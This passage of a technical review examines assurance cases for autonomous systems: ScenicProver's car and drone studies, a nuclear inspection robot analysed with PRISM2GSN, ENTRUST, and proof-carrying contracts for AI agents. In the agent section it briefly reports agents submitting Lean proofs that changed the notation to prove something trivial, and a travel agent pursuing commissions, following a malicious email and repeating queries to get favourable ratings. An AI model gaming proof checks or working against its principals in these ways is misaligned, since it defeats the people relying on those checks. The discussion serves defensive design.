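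Vin and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The scenario file had the same hash in both tests, but other code may have changed between them. The simulated radar may also occasionally fail even behind a wide car. Vin and colleagues say its chance of failure increases as the car's profile gets smaller, but they do not say the chance is zero above 1.8 m. They could settle the question by simulating some of the covered scenes.

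Until somebody does this, the comparison is poor evidence that the method saves time. Vin and colleagues report a stronger result after 15 minutes with the supplier guarantees than after eight hours without them. But with an observed failure rate of 6.12% and one percentage point lost to the brakes, the result without the guarantees would level off at about 92.9% even if the test ran for a year. If the observed failure rate had been 3.57%, as the guarantees imply, the same eight-hour test would have reached about 94.4%, only 0.2 points less than the result with the guarantees.

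Both tests also excluded rejected runs, including 559 out of 4,153 in the test without supplier guarantees. An auditor should ask why the tool rejected them, because a rule that happened to remove difficult scenes would make the car look safer.

### When a supplier guarantee is false

The example with 1,000 simulations shows how much a false guarantee can matter. Suppose the distance error exceeds 0.1 m in 5% of the scenes with a wide car and clear weather, although the suppliers promised that it never would. Suppose also that perception works perfectly in all other scenes. Its true success rate is then

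0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.9825,

which is lower than the "guaranteed" 0.9955. With the actuator at 0.99, the figure for the whole car should be 0.9725 instead of 0.9855. More simulations would make the error worse, because the tool never simulates the covered scenes and its bound would keep rising towards 1. In this example, the guarantee has to be false in only 1.3% of the covered scenes to make the perception bound wrong.

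A small number of simulations in the covered scenes would offer some protection. If perception failed in 2% of those scenes, 300 runs would have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one failure. Simulations only check simulated sensors, so the manufacturer would also need measurements from real ones.

Vin and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the sensors have to meet regulations of their own. A supplier's tests can never establish a probability of exactly 1, though. If the supplier has a measured figure, the manufacturer can use that instead. Suppose each supplier can show that its sensor stays within 0.1 m throughout at least 99.9% of runs in its rated conditions. The proof then gives 0.998 for the covered scenes, and the weak merge formula gives

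0.35 × 0.998 + 0.65 × 0.9931 = 0.9948.

The total is only slightly lower than 0.9955, and it now includes the supplier's remaining doubt. This calculation needs the general formula, so the manufacturer has to know the share of covered scenes. The shortcut that avoids this works only with a complete proof.

The figure must apply to whole runs, because the contract says "always". Datasheets more often describe single readings. If 99.9% of readings are accurate and errors are independent, a run of 100 readings has a 90.5% chance of being accurate throughout. A manufacturer who copied 99.9% from the datasheet into the contract would overstate the sensor's reliability over such a run by more than nine percentage points.

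### The drone study

The second study is of a quadrotor drone flying along a wall in wind. The drone must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and must move closer whenever it is at least 5.5 m from the wall or 5 m from the floor. Without the second requirement, a drone could satisfy the contract by hovering far from both surfaces and inspecting nothing, much like the car controller that always holds the brake on.

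The drone estimates its position by satellite and by visual-inertial odometry, which tracks features in camera images and combines them with motion measurements. Vin and colleagues assumed that the satellite estimate is accurate to 0.3 m when reception is good, and that the visual-inertial estimate is equally accurate when the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also assumed that the drone follows its speed commands closely enough if the crosswind is at most 5 m/s and the vertical wind at most 2 m/s. A manufacturer could check this assumption in a wind tunnel. Lean proofs covered the controllers and the filter that combines the position estimates.

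All the rated conditions held in 53% of the scenes, so the tool simulated only the other 47%. After eight hours, it had completed 1,738 simulations and could count 3,718 scenes, including those it had skipped. Vin and colleagues also ran 1,752 simulations of the whole drone without using the assumptions. Neither test produced a failure. The lower bound on the probability of success was 99.81% with the assumptions and 99.61% without them, both at 99.9% confidence.

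This is better evidence for weak merge than the braking study. The allowance for failure fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, about what one would expect from doubling the number of scenes. The combined method had reached 99.64% after only four hours. The whole-drone test also checks the assumptions, since about 930 of its runs must have been in rated conditions and the drone met its requirements in all of them.

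However, Vin and colleagues gave the drone's actuator assumption a probability of 1, whereas they gave the car's 0.99. With 0.99 for the drone too, the proof would have given only 99% for the covered scenes, and the weak merge formula would have given about 99.28%, less than the 99.61% from simple testing. After eight hours, the combined method gives a higher figure than simple testing only if all the assumptions together hold in more than about 99.6% of the covered scenes.

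Higher targets, such as the one failure in 10,000 demands that Adler and Klaes mention, make this harder. To show that rate at 99.9% confidence, a team would need about 69,000 scenes without a failure. Simulating them at the drone simulator's speed would take 13 days, which weak merge would reduce to about six. That is feasible, but the team would also need evidence that each assumption it adds to the case fails less than once in 10,000 runs.

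### Proofs written by a coding agent

Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took a lot of time. For the drone, which they consider similarly complex, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had the proofs in a few minutes. They already had experience from the braking study, so the comparison does not isolate the agent's contribution, but the difference is large.

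ScenicProver generates the theorem from the contract, and the agent supplies only the proof. An agent that has no permission to edit the contracts therefore cannot make its task easier by proving a weaker statement. The theorems use a library from *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) that combines words such as "always" and "next" with ordinary formulas about numbers. Lean's kernel then checks the proof. Anyone can submit an independent kernel to a public site for comparison (Lean, 2026).

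The translation from a Scenic component to Lean is still part of the trusted base. It handles only loop-free components that use arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum, maximum and rounding. The braking proof uses real numbers, but the simulated car runs Python code with floating-point numbers. A NaN like the one in the autopilot's roll limiter is not a real number, so the theorem does not cover a sensor that sends one. The team would have to deal with that case separately, even if an agent proved hundreds more such theorems.

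### From simulated runs to real ones

Vin and colleagues state that their bounds apply to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work. That gap includes the learned components, because neither study ran a trained network, although the tool can test one as a black box. Instead, the car's simulated camera adds a small random error to the true distance, and the drone's position estimates are also true values with errors added.

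It also matters how long errors last. The drone's simulator draws new measurement errors at every step. The drone's filter takes the median of the two current estimates and the previous filtered value, so a single bad reading has little effect. But a real camera over a featureless floor may give bad readings for several seconds, as the taxiing network might in glare. If satellite reception is also poor then, two of the filter's three values are bad and it can no longer remove the error.

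The Scenic program adds assumptions about how common different scenes are. If it makes clear weather and wide cars more common than they are on real roads, the proof covers more scenes and the guarantee rises, even though the car is the same. In the braking study, the proof covered 34% of scenes and perception failed in 5.4% of the rest, an overall failure rate of 3.6%. In a rainy country where the proof covered only 20%, the overall rate would be 4.3%, even if the supplier guarantees were true. A manufacturer would need weather records and traffic data to justify the program's proportions. A person would have to add this evidence, because the generated case has no entry for it.

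The union bound could also account for the simulator's errors. A team could recreate real test drives in the simulator and count how often the car succeeds in simulation but fails on the road. If this happens in at most 1% of scenes, the team can subtract another 0.01 from its guarantee. To show that 1% limit at 99.9% confidence, it would need 688 real drives, drawn from the conditions in which customers will use the car, with no such case.

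## A nuclear inspection robot: updating the case when the evidence changes

ScenicProver's guarantee of 94.59% applies to one version of the car. A new camera or a correction to the weather data would make the figure out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence, and people who manage the changes. When something changes, someone has to work out which claims it affects and renew the evidence for them. Doing this by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss a claim.

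Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework for keeping a case up to date from design through operation to later modifications. They built one part of it, a plug-in called PRISM2GSN that rewrites a GSN argument when an engineer changes a formal property. Their example, a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility, is an illustrative design, and they report no trials with a real robot.

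### The safety wrapper

The robot is a small ground vehicle that visits four waypoints in a fixed order. At each one it measures radiation and sends the reading to a remote station. It must stay out of restricted zones and end the mission early if its battery runs low.

A program called the safety wrapper receives the commands from the navigation software or a human operator and decides whether to pass them on. It has three modes:

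- **Patrol:** The robot follows its route at full speed.
- **Caution:** If the dose rate exceeds a first threshold, the robot continues at reduced speed.
- **Emergency Retrieval:** If the dose rate exceeds a second, higher threshold, the robot stops and waits for someone to recover it.

In the last two modes, the wrapper ignores commands from the operator and the navigator, so that nobody can override it by mistake.

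Stopping may be the wrong response, because it leaves the robot where the radiation is high and may expose whoever comes to fetch it. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the mode as an "immediate withdrawal" when they discuss regulation, although the robot stops in both their models. Only a hazard analysis can determine whether the robot should stop or withdraw.

### Two models of the same robot

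The first model is written in RoboChart, which describes robot software as state machines. The model checker FDR4 checks it against eight requirements, and the paper gives the results for two of them. The wrapper never gets stuck, and it is deterministic, meaning that the same events always lead to the same behaviour. FDR4 examined 209 states to establish this.

Another requirement covers the robot's speed. The next event must be a command for full speed after a green reading, for low speed after an amber one, and to stop after a red one. FDR4 checks that the wrapper cannot produce any sequence of events that the specification forbids. A wrapper that did nothing after a red reading would pass this check, because it would not produce a forbidden sequence. The proof that the wrapper never gets stuck rules this out, so the two results together show that the right command follows, but not how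 soon.

The second model is for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that also analysed TaxiNet. Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. If the robot arrives safely, it has an 8% chance of a warning-level reading and a 2% chance of a critical one. A move uses 20% of the battery in Patrol mode and 10% in Caution mode. One can calculate from the published listing that about 93.2% of missions succeed, 3.9% end in a forbidden zone and 2.9% end with the robot halted in Emergency Retrieval.

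### Following one property through PRISM2GSN

The engineers keep their PRISM properties in a file. One of them, `P=? [F loc=5]`, asks for the probability that the robot ever enters a forbidden zone, which the model represents as location 5. The answer of 3.9% is hard to use in an argument, because a claim needs a limit. Suppose the team decides that 3% is acceptable and changes the property to `P<=0.03 [F loc=5]`. When an engineer saves the file, the plug-in does the following:

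1. It notices the change and starts a job in the background.
2. It finds the robot's PRISM model in the same project and runs PRISM on it.
3. It searches PRISM's text output for the results, which may be true or false, a probability, or an expected value.
4. It writes a new argument in the format used by AdvoCATE, the assurance-case editor from the Swift and rover studies.

The top goal of the new argument is that the robot satisfies the properties. A strategy comes below it, followed by one goal for each property. Each of these goals has the property's formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. The result for the changed property is "false", because 3.9% is more than 3%. The paper describes no special treatment for a false result, so someone has to notice it and mark the goal above it as unsupported.

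The team might then improve the robot's localisation until the chance of entering a forbidden zone is 0.7% per move. PRISM would give about 2.7% for the mission, and the property would hold. The 0.7% would need its own evidence, such as 427 test moves without an entry, which would support it at 95% confidence. The generated argument has no goal for this evidence because it contains only the properties, not the numbers in the model.

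The engineer enters the new figure by editing the model file, but the plug-in, as the paper describes it, responds only when someone saves a property file. Until then, the diagram would still show "false", which is at least an error on the safe side. If tests had instead shown a risk of 2% per move, the true figure for the mission would be about 7.6%, but the diagram would still show the old model's result. People may be less likely to check for such errors in a diagram they expect to update automatically. The plug-in should therefore also watch the model file and record a hash of it next to each result, as ScenicProver does for its scenario files.

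### What exists and what is planned

Abeywickrama and colleagues add labels to the argument's goals to connect it with later events. One label gives the estimated cost of renewing the evidence, another identifies the monitor that will check an assumption in operation, and another marks a goal whose evidence is still to come. These labels become trace links once someone fills in the names of the actual models, properties and monitors.

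| Part of the framework | State in 2025 |
|---|---|
| PRISM results in the argument | Automatic when an engineer saves a property file |
| RoboChart and FDR4 results in the argument | Linked by hand |
| Labels for monitors, costs and missing evidence | Added by hand after generation |
| Run-time monitors and confidence scores | Planned |
| Automatic impact analysis after a change | Planned |
| Learning-enabled components | Planned |

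People add the labels after the plug-in has generated the argument, and the paper does not explain how the labels survive when the plug-in regenerates it. If the plug-in overwrites them, the engineers have to restore the links by hand after every change.

In the planned impact analysis, a team would collect the changes to the models, the monitor logs and any incident reports. Software would follow the trace links and sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. The team would then decide whether each invalid or uncertain goal needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, based on cost and importance for safety. For example, if a monitor recorded warning-level readings twice as often as the model assumes, every goal that depends on the 8% figure would be reopened.

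This works only where somebody has recorded the link. The speed limit in Caution mode appears in both the RoboChart and the PRISM models, but only the PRISM results reach the argument automatically. If an engineer changed the limit in one model but not the other, the argument could cite two proofs that assume different speed limits.

### A formula that does not match its description

The two models already disagree, and a closer look at one property shows how. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the property

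`P>=1 [F (rad=1 & sw=1)]`

as a guarantee that "warning-level radiation always triggers entry into Caution mode". In the formula, `rad=1` is a warning-level reading, `sw=1` is Caution mode, and F means "at some point". The formula therefore means that, with probability 1, the robot at some point has a warning-level reading and is in Caution mode. It doesn't require the wrapper to respond to every warning, and it does require every mission to have one.

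The robot makes at most four moves, each with about an 8% chance of a warning, so the probability of at least one warning during a mission is below 29%. PRISM should therefore report the property as false, however well the wrapper works. But on a patrol long enough for warnings to be practically certain, a wrapper that ignored nine out of ten warnings could still pass.

The paper shows the PRISM results only in screenshots, and its text does not discuss the result for this property. The text says only in general terms that the properties are used to confirm that the wrapper enforces its safety policies.

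A formula that matches the description is

`P>=1 [G (rad=1 => F sw=1)]`

where G means "at every step". Whenever there is a warning, Caution mode must follow. If the robot has to react within a certain time, the formula also needs a deadline.

The corrected property is false for the published model too, but this time because of a real problem. Navigation and mode changes are separate steps in the PRISM model, and nothing makes the robot wait for the wrapper. It can receive a warning, drive on to the next waypoint at full speed, and replace the warning with a new reading before the wrapper has changed the mode. If all available steps are equally likely, as PRISM assumes for this kind of model, about 27% of missions have a warning but only 18% ever enter Caution mode, so in about 9% of missions the robot never responds to the warning as it should.

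The RoboChart specification forbids this behaviour because it requires the right speed command directly after each reading. The PRISM model could match the specification with two extra conditions. The robot may move in Patrol mode only if the last reading was safe, and in Caution mode only if the last reading was not critical. The corrected formula would then be true, and the original would still be false.

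At least one other property has the opposite problem, because it can be false even when the wrapper works correctly. It is supposed to show that the operator's commands have no effect outside Patrol mode, and the model enforces this. But the variable in the formula records whether the operator has *ever* given a command, and nothing resets it. If the operator steers the robot during Patrol mode and a warning follows, the property is false.

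Four further properties concern expected totals, such as the number of moves before the mission ends. According to the paper, a completed emergency retrieval counts as an end, but the listing contains no step that leads there, so a halted robot stays where it is forever. PRISM gives an infinite expected total whenever there is a chance that the mission never ends. A program that copies results into a diagram would not flag this, though a person would be suspicious of an infinite number of moves on a route with four waypoints.

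PRISM2GSN keeps the formula and the result together, which prevents copying errors and gives readers the information they need to find mistakes like these. It cannot check whether the formula expresses the claim, so if it doesn't, each regenerated case has a new date but repeats the same mistake.

In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk with templates. An engineer writes the requirement in a restricted form of English, and software generates the formula from it, sends it to FDR, PRISM or Isabelle, and adds the result to the case. Once a specialist has checked the template for "whenever X happens, Y follows", engineers can use it for many requirements. Someone still has to choose the right template and write the requirement in the restricted form, which Yan and colleagues say is the only manual step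 when a requirement changes. Their method also brings FDR results into the case automatically, which PRISM2GSN does not.

### ENTRUST: new evidence during operation

Researchers were trying to update assurance cases during operation long before PRISM2GSN. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) called for continuous assurance of software that changes its own behaviour. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) described a process in which people and the system together add evidence and arguments throughout the system's life.

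In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues turned the idea into a method called ENTRUST and tried it on two proof-of-concept systems. Before deployment, engineers verify the controller that adapts the software and write a partial assurance case. Whenever conditions change, the software models its options, verifies them and chooses one. It then adds the missing evidence to the case without needing anyone's approval.

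One of the systems is an underwater vehicle that measures properties of the ocean. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. Suppose it travels at 2 m/s with a sensor that takes five measurements per second, 90% of them accurate. In the 5 seconds it takes to cover 10 metres, it gets 22.5 accurate measurements on average. If the sensor slows to four measurements per second, the average drops to 18. The controller then searches for another configuration, such as a speed of 1.6 m/s, which brings the average back to 22.5. If each measurement uses 4 joules, the sensor uses 100 joules over 10 metres, so both requirements hold and the calculation becomes new evidence for the case.

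If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle must stop, because verification takes time and the old evidence no longer applies while it is running. The second system, which trades currencies, skips the order instead.

ENTRUST goes further than PRISM2GSN by producing new evidence without waiting for an engineer to save a file. This is safe only because the engineers decide beforehand what may change. The controller may adjust the speed and switch sensors on or off, but it may not rewrite the requirements. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct, and their method does not cover formalising them. If someone had written a formula like the one for Caution mode, ENTRUST would have verified the wrong property after every change, perhaps hundreds of times in a single mission.

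### Automatic release decisions for AI systems

Software companies often release new versions of an AI system weekly or even daily, which leaves little time to revise a long document. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao proposes the Composable Assurance Framework for this situation. The framework stores each safety claim as a small, software-readable record called a Formal Safety Assertion. The record contains the property's name, a description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions. A hash ties each record to one exact version of a model or data set.

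"Formal" here refers to the format of the record. The record can hold the result of a proof, but in Zhao's examples the evidence comes from tests, training logs and monitoring.

The framework uses rules to calculate new assertions from old ones. When something changes, it follows the links forward and recalculates only what depends on the change. A program then compares the results with a release policy and either permits or blocks the new version.

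Zhao demonstrates this with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The original 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 95%. The team adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and the framework calculates a weighted average of 92%. This is correct for the whole collection, but the material users receive may have a different accuracy. If half of their questions concern the new documents, it is 87.5%.

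Another rule is unsafe as a general lower bound. For two models that vote on an answer, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests using the lower score as a conservative estimate. But the models may fail on different inputs, so in the worst case both are robust on only 40% of inputs, by the same reasoning as ScenicProver's union bound. If a tie counts as a failure, the guaranteed robustness of the combined system is only 0.4. Such a rule needs a proof, or at least a review, before a program uses it to approve releases, because an error in it affects every system that combines models in this way.

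After release, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds errors in 5% of them, up from 2%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the true error rate may be below 4%. Zhao suggests adding confidence intervals in a later version.

Returning to the old version may not help anyway. In the example, the error rate probably rose because users started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, and an older version is unlikely to cover them better. An automatic response suits a fault that the new version introduced, but when the users have changed, someone has to find out what they now need.

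Zhao also proposes signed expert reviews for matters that no measurement can settle, such as ethical questions. The policy could then require both a test score and a person's approval. This is a sensible addition, but the demonstration does not include it.

| | PRISM2GSN | ENTRUST | Composable Assurance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an update | A saved property file | A change in the system or its surroundings | A new model or data set, or a monitoring result |
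| What the software updates | PRISM results and their GSN argument | Evidence for the chosen configuration | Assertions that depend on the change |
| What people have to settle first | Formulas and model | Requirements and permitted adaptations | Measures, rules and release policy |
| Trial on a learning-enabled component | None | None described for the two example systems | Chatbot walk-through with illustrative numbers |

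None of the three papers therefore provides test results showing that the method works on a learning-enabled component. Zhao's example contains two such components, a model that finds documents and a model that writes answers, but it explains the procedure without measuring how well it works. A convincing trial would take a system with a known history of faults and count how many the automatic gate would have stopped and how many harmless releases it would have blocked.

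### What the nuclear regulators ask for

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It sets out principles, and the regulators state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. Each will still make its own assessment, so acceptance in one country does not bind the others.

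Abeywickrama and colleagues summarise its chapter on documentation as a call for transparent assurance documents that evolve with the system. According to other chapters, these documents must show that operators control the risks adequately and explain how. Operators should identify the existing standards that apply, find where AI does not fit them, and describe how they deal with the remaining risk. An AI system that acts with little human involvement must also stay consistent with a change-control and notification process agreed in advance.

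The last point limits how much of the updating can be left to software. A tool may regenerate an argument within seconds, but the operator still has to know which changes need the regulator's attention. ENTRUST offers a possible model. The operator and the regulator could agree beforehand on a range of permitted configurations, and the system could adapt within that range and record each change.

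The regulators also give an example of how far an impact analysis may have to reach. An AI system analyzes maintenance data for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown may trip the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. Trace links that stopped at the edge of the AI system would not show this effect, so someone who understands the whole plant has to link the maintenance plan to the reactor's safety case.

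In their principles, the regulators recommend the simplest suitable technology and several independent layers of protection. They also suggest placing simple technology alongside AI to prevent its unknown failures from causing harm. The safety wrapper fits this suggestion well, because with only three modes it is simple enough to verify, and it could supervise a learned navigation system. The robot in the study has no learned navigation system, so the hardest part of such a case is still to be written.

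Abeywickrama and colleagues also match the three modes to the regulators' risk categories, but this match is less convincing. They assign Caution mode to the third category, which is for systems whose failure could be serious but whose output people can check before anyone acts on it. In Caution mode, however, the wrapper ignores the operator.

In 2024, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. Operators therefore know which rules apply, but not how much evidence will be enough for an autonomous robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

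## Proof-carrying contracts for AI agents: who answers for each assumption

The nuclear robot's engineers knew its waypoints and modes before they verified anything. An AI agent that books a trip decides what to do as it goes, and it may belong to a company whose interests differ from the customer's. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore proposes that the agent prove that each action is acceptable just before taking it.

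"Contract" here means an agreement between two parties, who write its limits in a formal language. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, such as one that makes bookings, it must supply a proof that the limits will hold throughout the operation. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. Finding a proof can be hard, but the agent can leave that to a separate AI prover.

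### The travel contract

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three limits apply at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the fee when the agency's agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

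Each tool has a model, a relation D that lists the states that may occur while the tool runs. If C stands for the three limits and the agent sees the view *v*, it must prove the following about a call with input *i*:

for every state *s* that fits *v* and satisfies C, D allows at least one state *s′*, and every *s′* that D allows satisfies C.

Suppose the agent has booked the first night for 900 euros and now tries to book the second for 1,200. The model allows the recorded total to be 900 or 2,100 during the call. Since 2,100 is over the 2,000-euro limit, the statement is false and has no valid proof. The agent can still spend 1,100 euros on the other two nights, in any split. A fixed rule of at most 600 euros per night would also protect the budget, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it would reject a safe plan of 900, 500 and 500.

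The agent has to allow for whatever it cannot see. If it knew only that the total so far was at most 1,200 euros, it could prove a booking safe only if the booking cost 800 euros or less. The proof must also cover changes that may occur while the agent is writing the proof.

D must allow at least one state, because otherwise the proof could be empty. If the model did not cover a call, the claim that "every state it allows satisfies C" would be true automatically, much as an assume-guarantee contract holds when its assumption is false.

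The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents submitting Lean proofs changed the notation so that they only had to prove something trivial.

In the example, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet, and it tries to send the passport to an address from a malicious email. Because neither call has a valid proof, the Airlock rejects both without detecting the motive or the attack.

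### From records to money and rooms

The paper's first theorem shows that the total in the Airlock's records never exceeds 2,000 euros, provided that the checker, the Airlock and the tool models are correct. The family cares about the money that leaves its account, so the argument needs further conditions.

**Coverage** means that a tool's model includes every recorded state that can occur while the tool runs, including intermediate states and changes other people cause. Coverage could fail if the booking tool lost its connection and retried. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and proves that a 600-euro booking is safe because the model includes no total above 1,500. If the tool records the retry as a new booking, the total becomes 2,100 even though the proof is valid. The paper's payment example avoids this by using the same identification number for every retry.

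Intermediate states matter because a tool can overspend before it finishes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) also sets budgets for agents and ends a contract automatically after a violation. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, the paper distinguishes stopping later calls from preventing an overrun within a call.

**Fidelity** means that the records remain a true description of the world. For payments, it comes down to a chain of inequalities:

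money charged ≤ limits issued by the payment provider ≤ amounts recorded by the Airlock ≤ 2,000 euros.

The agent's proofs support only the last inequality. The middle one holds if the Airlock records every payment instruction before sending it and nobody else can send one. Programmers can prove the first condition from the code, but the second depends on who has the account's credentials. The first inequality depends on the payment provider. If the provider let charges exceed a limit by 5%, the records could show 1,950 euros when the actual charges were 2,047.50 euros. The Airlock would then have to record each limit plus 5%.

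Recording limits in advance has a drawback. The ledger in the paper never lowers an entry, so if the first hotel cancels and refunds the 900 euros, the agent can still spend only 1,100 euros on all three nights.

For a hotel room, fidelity depends on what the record means. If it means "the service confirmed this booking", it stays true after a cancellation, and the agency could collect its fee for a cancelled booking. If it means "the hotel is holding this room", a cancellation makes it false. This second meaning requires the hotel to keep the room until a stated date, and the agent to prove when it claims the fee that this date has not passed.

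A third condition, adequacy, is that the parties get what they want whenever accurate records satisfy the limits and the goal. The travel contract's formula for success, for example, requires a booked hotel for each of the three nights but doesn't mention a town. An agent could therefore book three well-rated hotels in three different countries, obtain the visa and collect the 300 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example in which the flight and hotel dates don't match, and suggest that AI assistants could look for such cases before anyone signs.

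The whole argument also requires that the agent have no way to reach the protected accounts and records except through the Airlock.

### Ratings that count as true by agreement

No formula can express whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract. The expert can be a person, but here it is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. It rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the parties agree to treat its rating as true. The proof for a booking then only has to show that the recorded rating is at least 7.

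The Airlock keeps each rating and returns it if the agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence. Without this rule, an agent could repeat the question until it got the answer it wanted. If a poor hotel had a 20% chance of a 7 on each attempt, an agent that asked ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one 7.

The agent can still ask about many hotels. With the same 20% error rate, about four out of 20 poor hotels would receive a 7, and an agent looking for commissions could choose among those four. The expert's average error on ordinary hotels would therefore understate this risk. Hotels can also write their descriptions to get a higher rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading examples and specifying what evidence it receives. Its test results belong in the assurance case as non-formal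 evidence, because the proof covers only how the rating is used.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a related practice for coding agents. When an agent makes a judgement that no program can check, it saves its reasons and the inputs it used. If an input changes, an automatic check fails and the agent has to reconsider. Other agents can also review old judgements at any time. A travel contract could likewise require a rating to be reconsidered when a hotel's photos change. But if reviews were unlimited, a party that disliked a rating could keep asking for another, so the parties should agree beforehand what counts as new evidence.

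The family also needs to know that the agreed model produced the rating. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), the proof is about 19 megabytes and takes a verifier about 17 seconds to check. The computation per graphics processor is about 72 times that of running the model normally, which may be acceptable for a few hotel ratings. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all agree, so somebody has to compare them. Even then, the proof would show only which model produced the rating, and the rating could still be wrong.

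### Who answers for what

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange these conditions as a tree in an illustrative assurance case. The tree's first level has six branches: the checker, coverage, the start and control of the contract, correct execution, fidelity and adequacy. They divide fidelity into four groups because its conditions usually involve several parties.

Coloured tags show how the parties deal with each condition. They may have a proof, a named party that takes responsibility, a measure that reduces the risk, or an agreement to accept the risk. One condition can have several tags. The assignments in the paper are only examples. For the travel contract, they might look like this:

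| Condition | Support | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only true statements | Assumed, with a second checker to reduce the risk | Airlock's provider |
| The contract starts within its limits and the Airlock keeps it there | Proof from the tool models | Developer of the control routine |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Check of the running software before signing, and tests | Airlock's provider |
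| Tool models include all effects (coverage) | Proof, given conditions on tools and services | Developers of the tools |
| Only recorded payment instructions reach the provider (fidelity: custody) | Proof about the program and review of access rights | Tool developer, Airlock's provider and payment provider |
| Booking replies follow the agreed format and rules (fidelity: formal interface) | Tests and the service's commitment | Booking service |
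| The Airlock records each reply correctly (fidelity: formal interface) | Proof or tests of the receiving program | Its developer and operator |
| The hotel keeps confirmed rooms (fidelity: external behaviour) | The hotel's commitment and its past record | Hotel |
| "Booked" and "rated" mean what the parties intend (fidelity: agreed meaning) | Decision and review | Family and agency |
| The limits protect what the family cares about (adequacy) | Proof of the formal part, with accepted risk for omissions | Family and agency |

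The paper's diagram tags fidelity as a whole as proved, because it follows mathematically from the conditions below it. But one of those conditions may be a hotel's promise. An auditor who looked only at the top level could mistake that promise for a theorem, and could make the same mistake with the supplier guarantees that ScenicProver entered at 100%. Each proved branch should therefore also show the weakest kind of evidence below it.

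Naming a responsible party does not make a condition true. Even if the hotel agrees to pay compensation for cancelled rooms, the family may still have nowhere to sleep after a cancellation. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same distinction and require evidence as well as a commitment. They suggest that a contract could refund money automatically when the payment provider's statement shows a charge that the records do not cover. This refund mechanism would need its own coverage and fidelity argument because it is another tool that acts on records.

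*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an experimental proposal for agent contracts, focuses on compensation. Each contract must include liability terms, which the parties sign and which extend to subcontractors. The proposal is an individual draft, not an internet standard. Such a rule could settle who pays if the agency hires another agent to find the rooms, but the family would still need evidence that the rooms will be available.

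### Reusing an argument and tracing a change

Writing all these models and arguments for a single holiday would take far too much work, so Ciliberto and colleagues package tools in capability modules. A module contains the tools, their models, an account of what the records mean, and proofs of coverage and fidelity under stated conditions. It also describes what may change while none of its tools is running, such as late charges for an earlier booking.

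The payment module in the paper has two main conditions. First, only the module's own program may add entries to the register of payment instructions, and nobody can change or remove them. Second, an instruction may reach the provider only through that program, after the program has registered it. The register's coverage and fidelity follow from these conditions. The module does not include the 2,000-euro limit, so a company could use the same proofs for an office budget of 50,000 euros.

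To combine the payment module with a booking module, someone has to check that neither makes changes that the other's proofs rule out. A booking service that charged a saved card directly would fail this check, because money could leave the account without an entry in the payment register. If the check succeeds, the proofs of coverage and fidelity also hold for the combined system. The parties still have to supply the limits, the control routine that starts and ends the contract, and the argument for adequacy.

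The same structure helps when a service changes. If the payment provider starts accepting instructions from a phone app as well as from the Airlock, the second condition of the payment module becomes false. An engineer can follow the trace links from that condition to the module's fidelity argument, and from there to every contract that uses the module. A contract that uses only the booking module needs no review unless its argument relies on the payment module in some other way.

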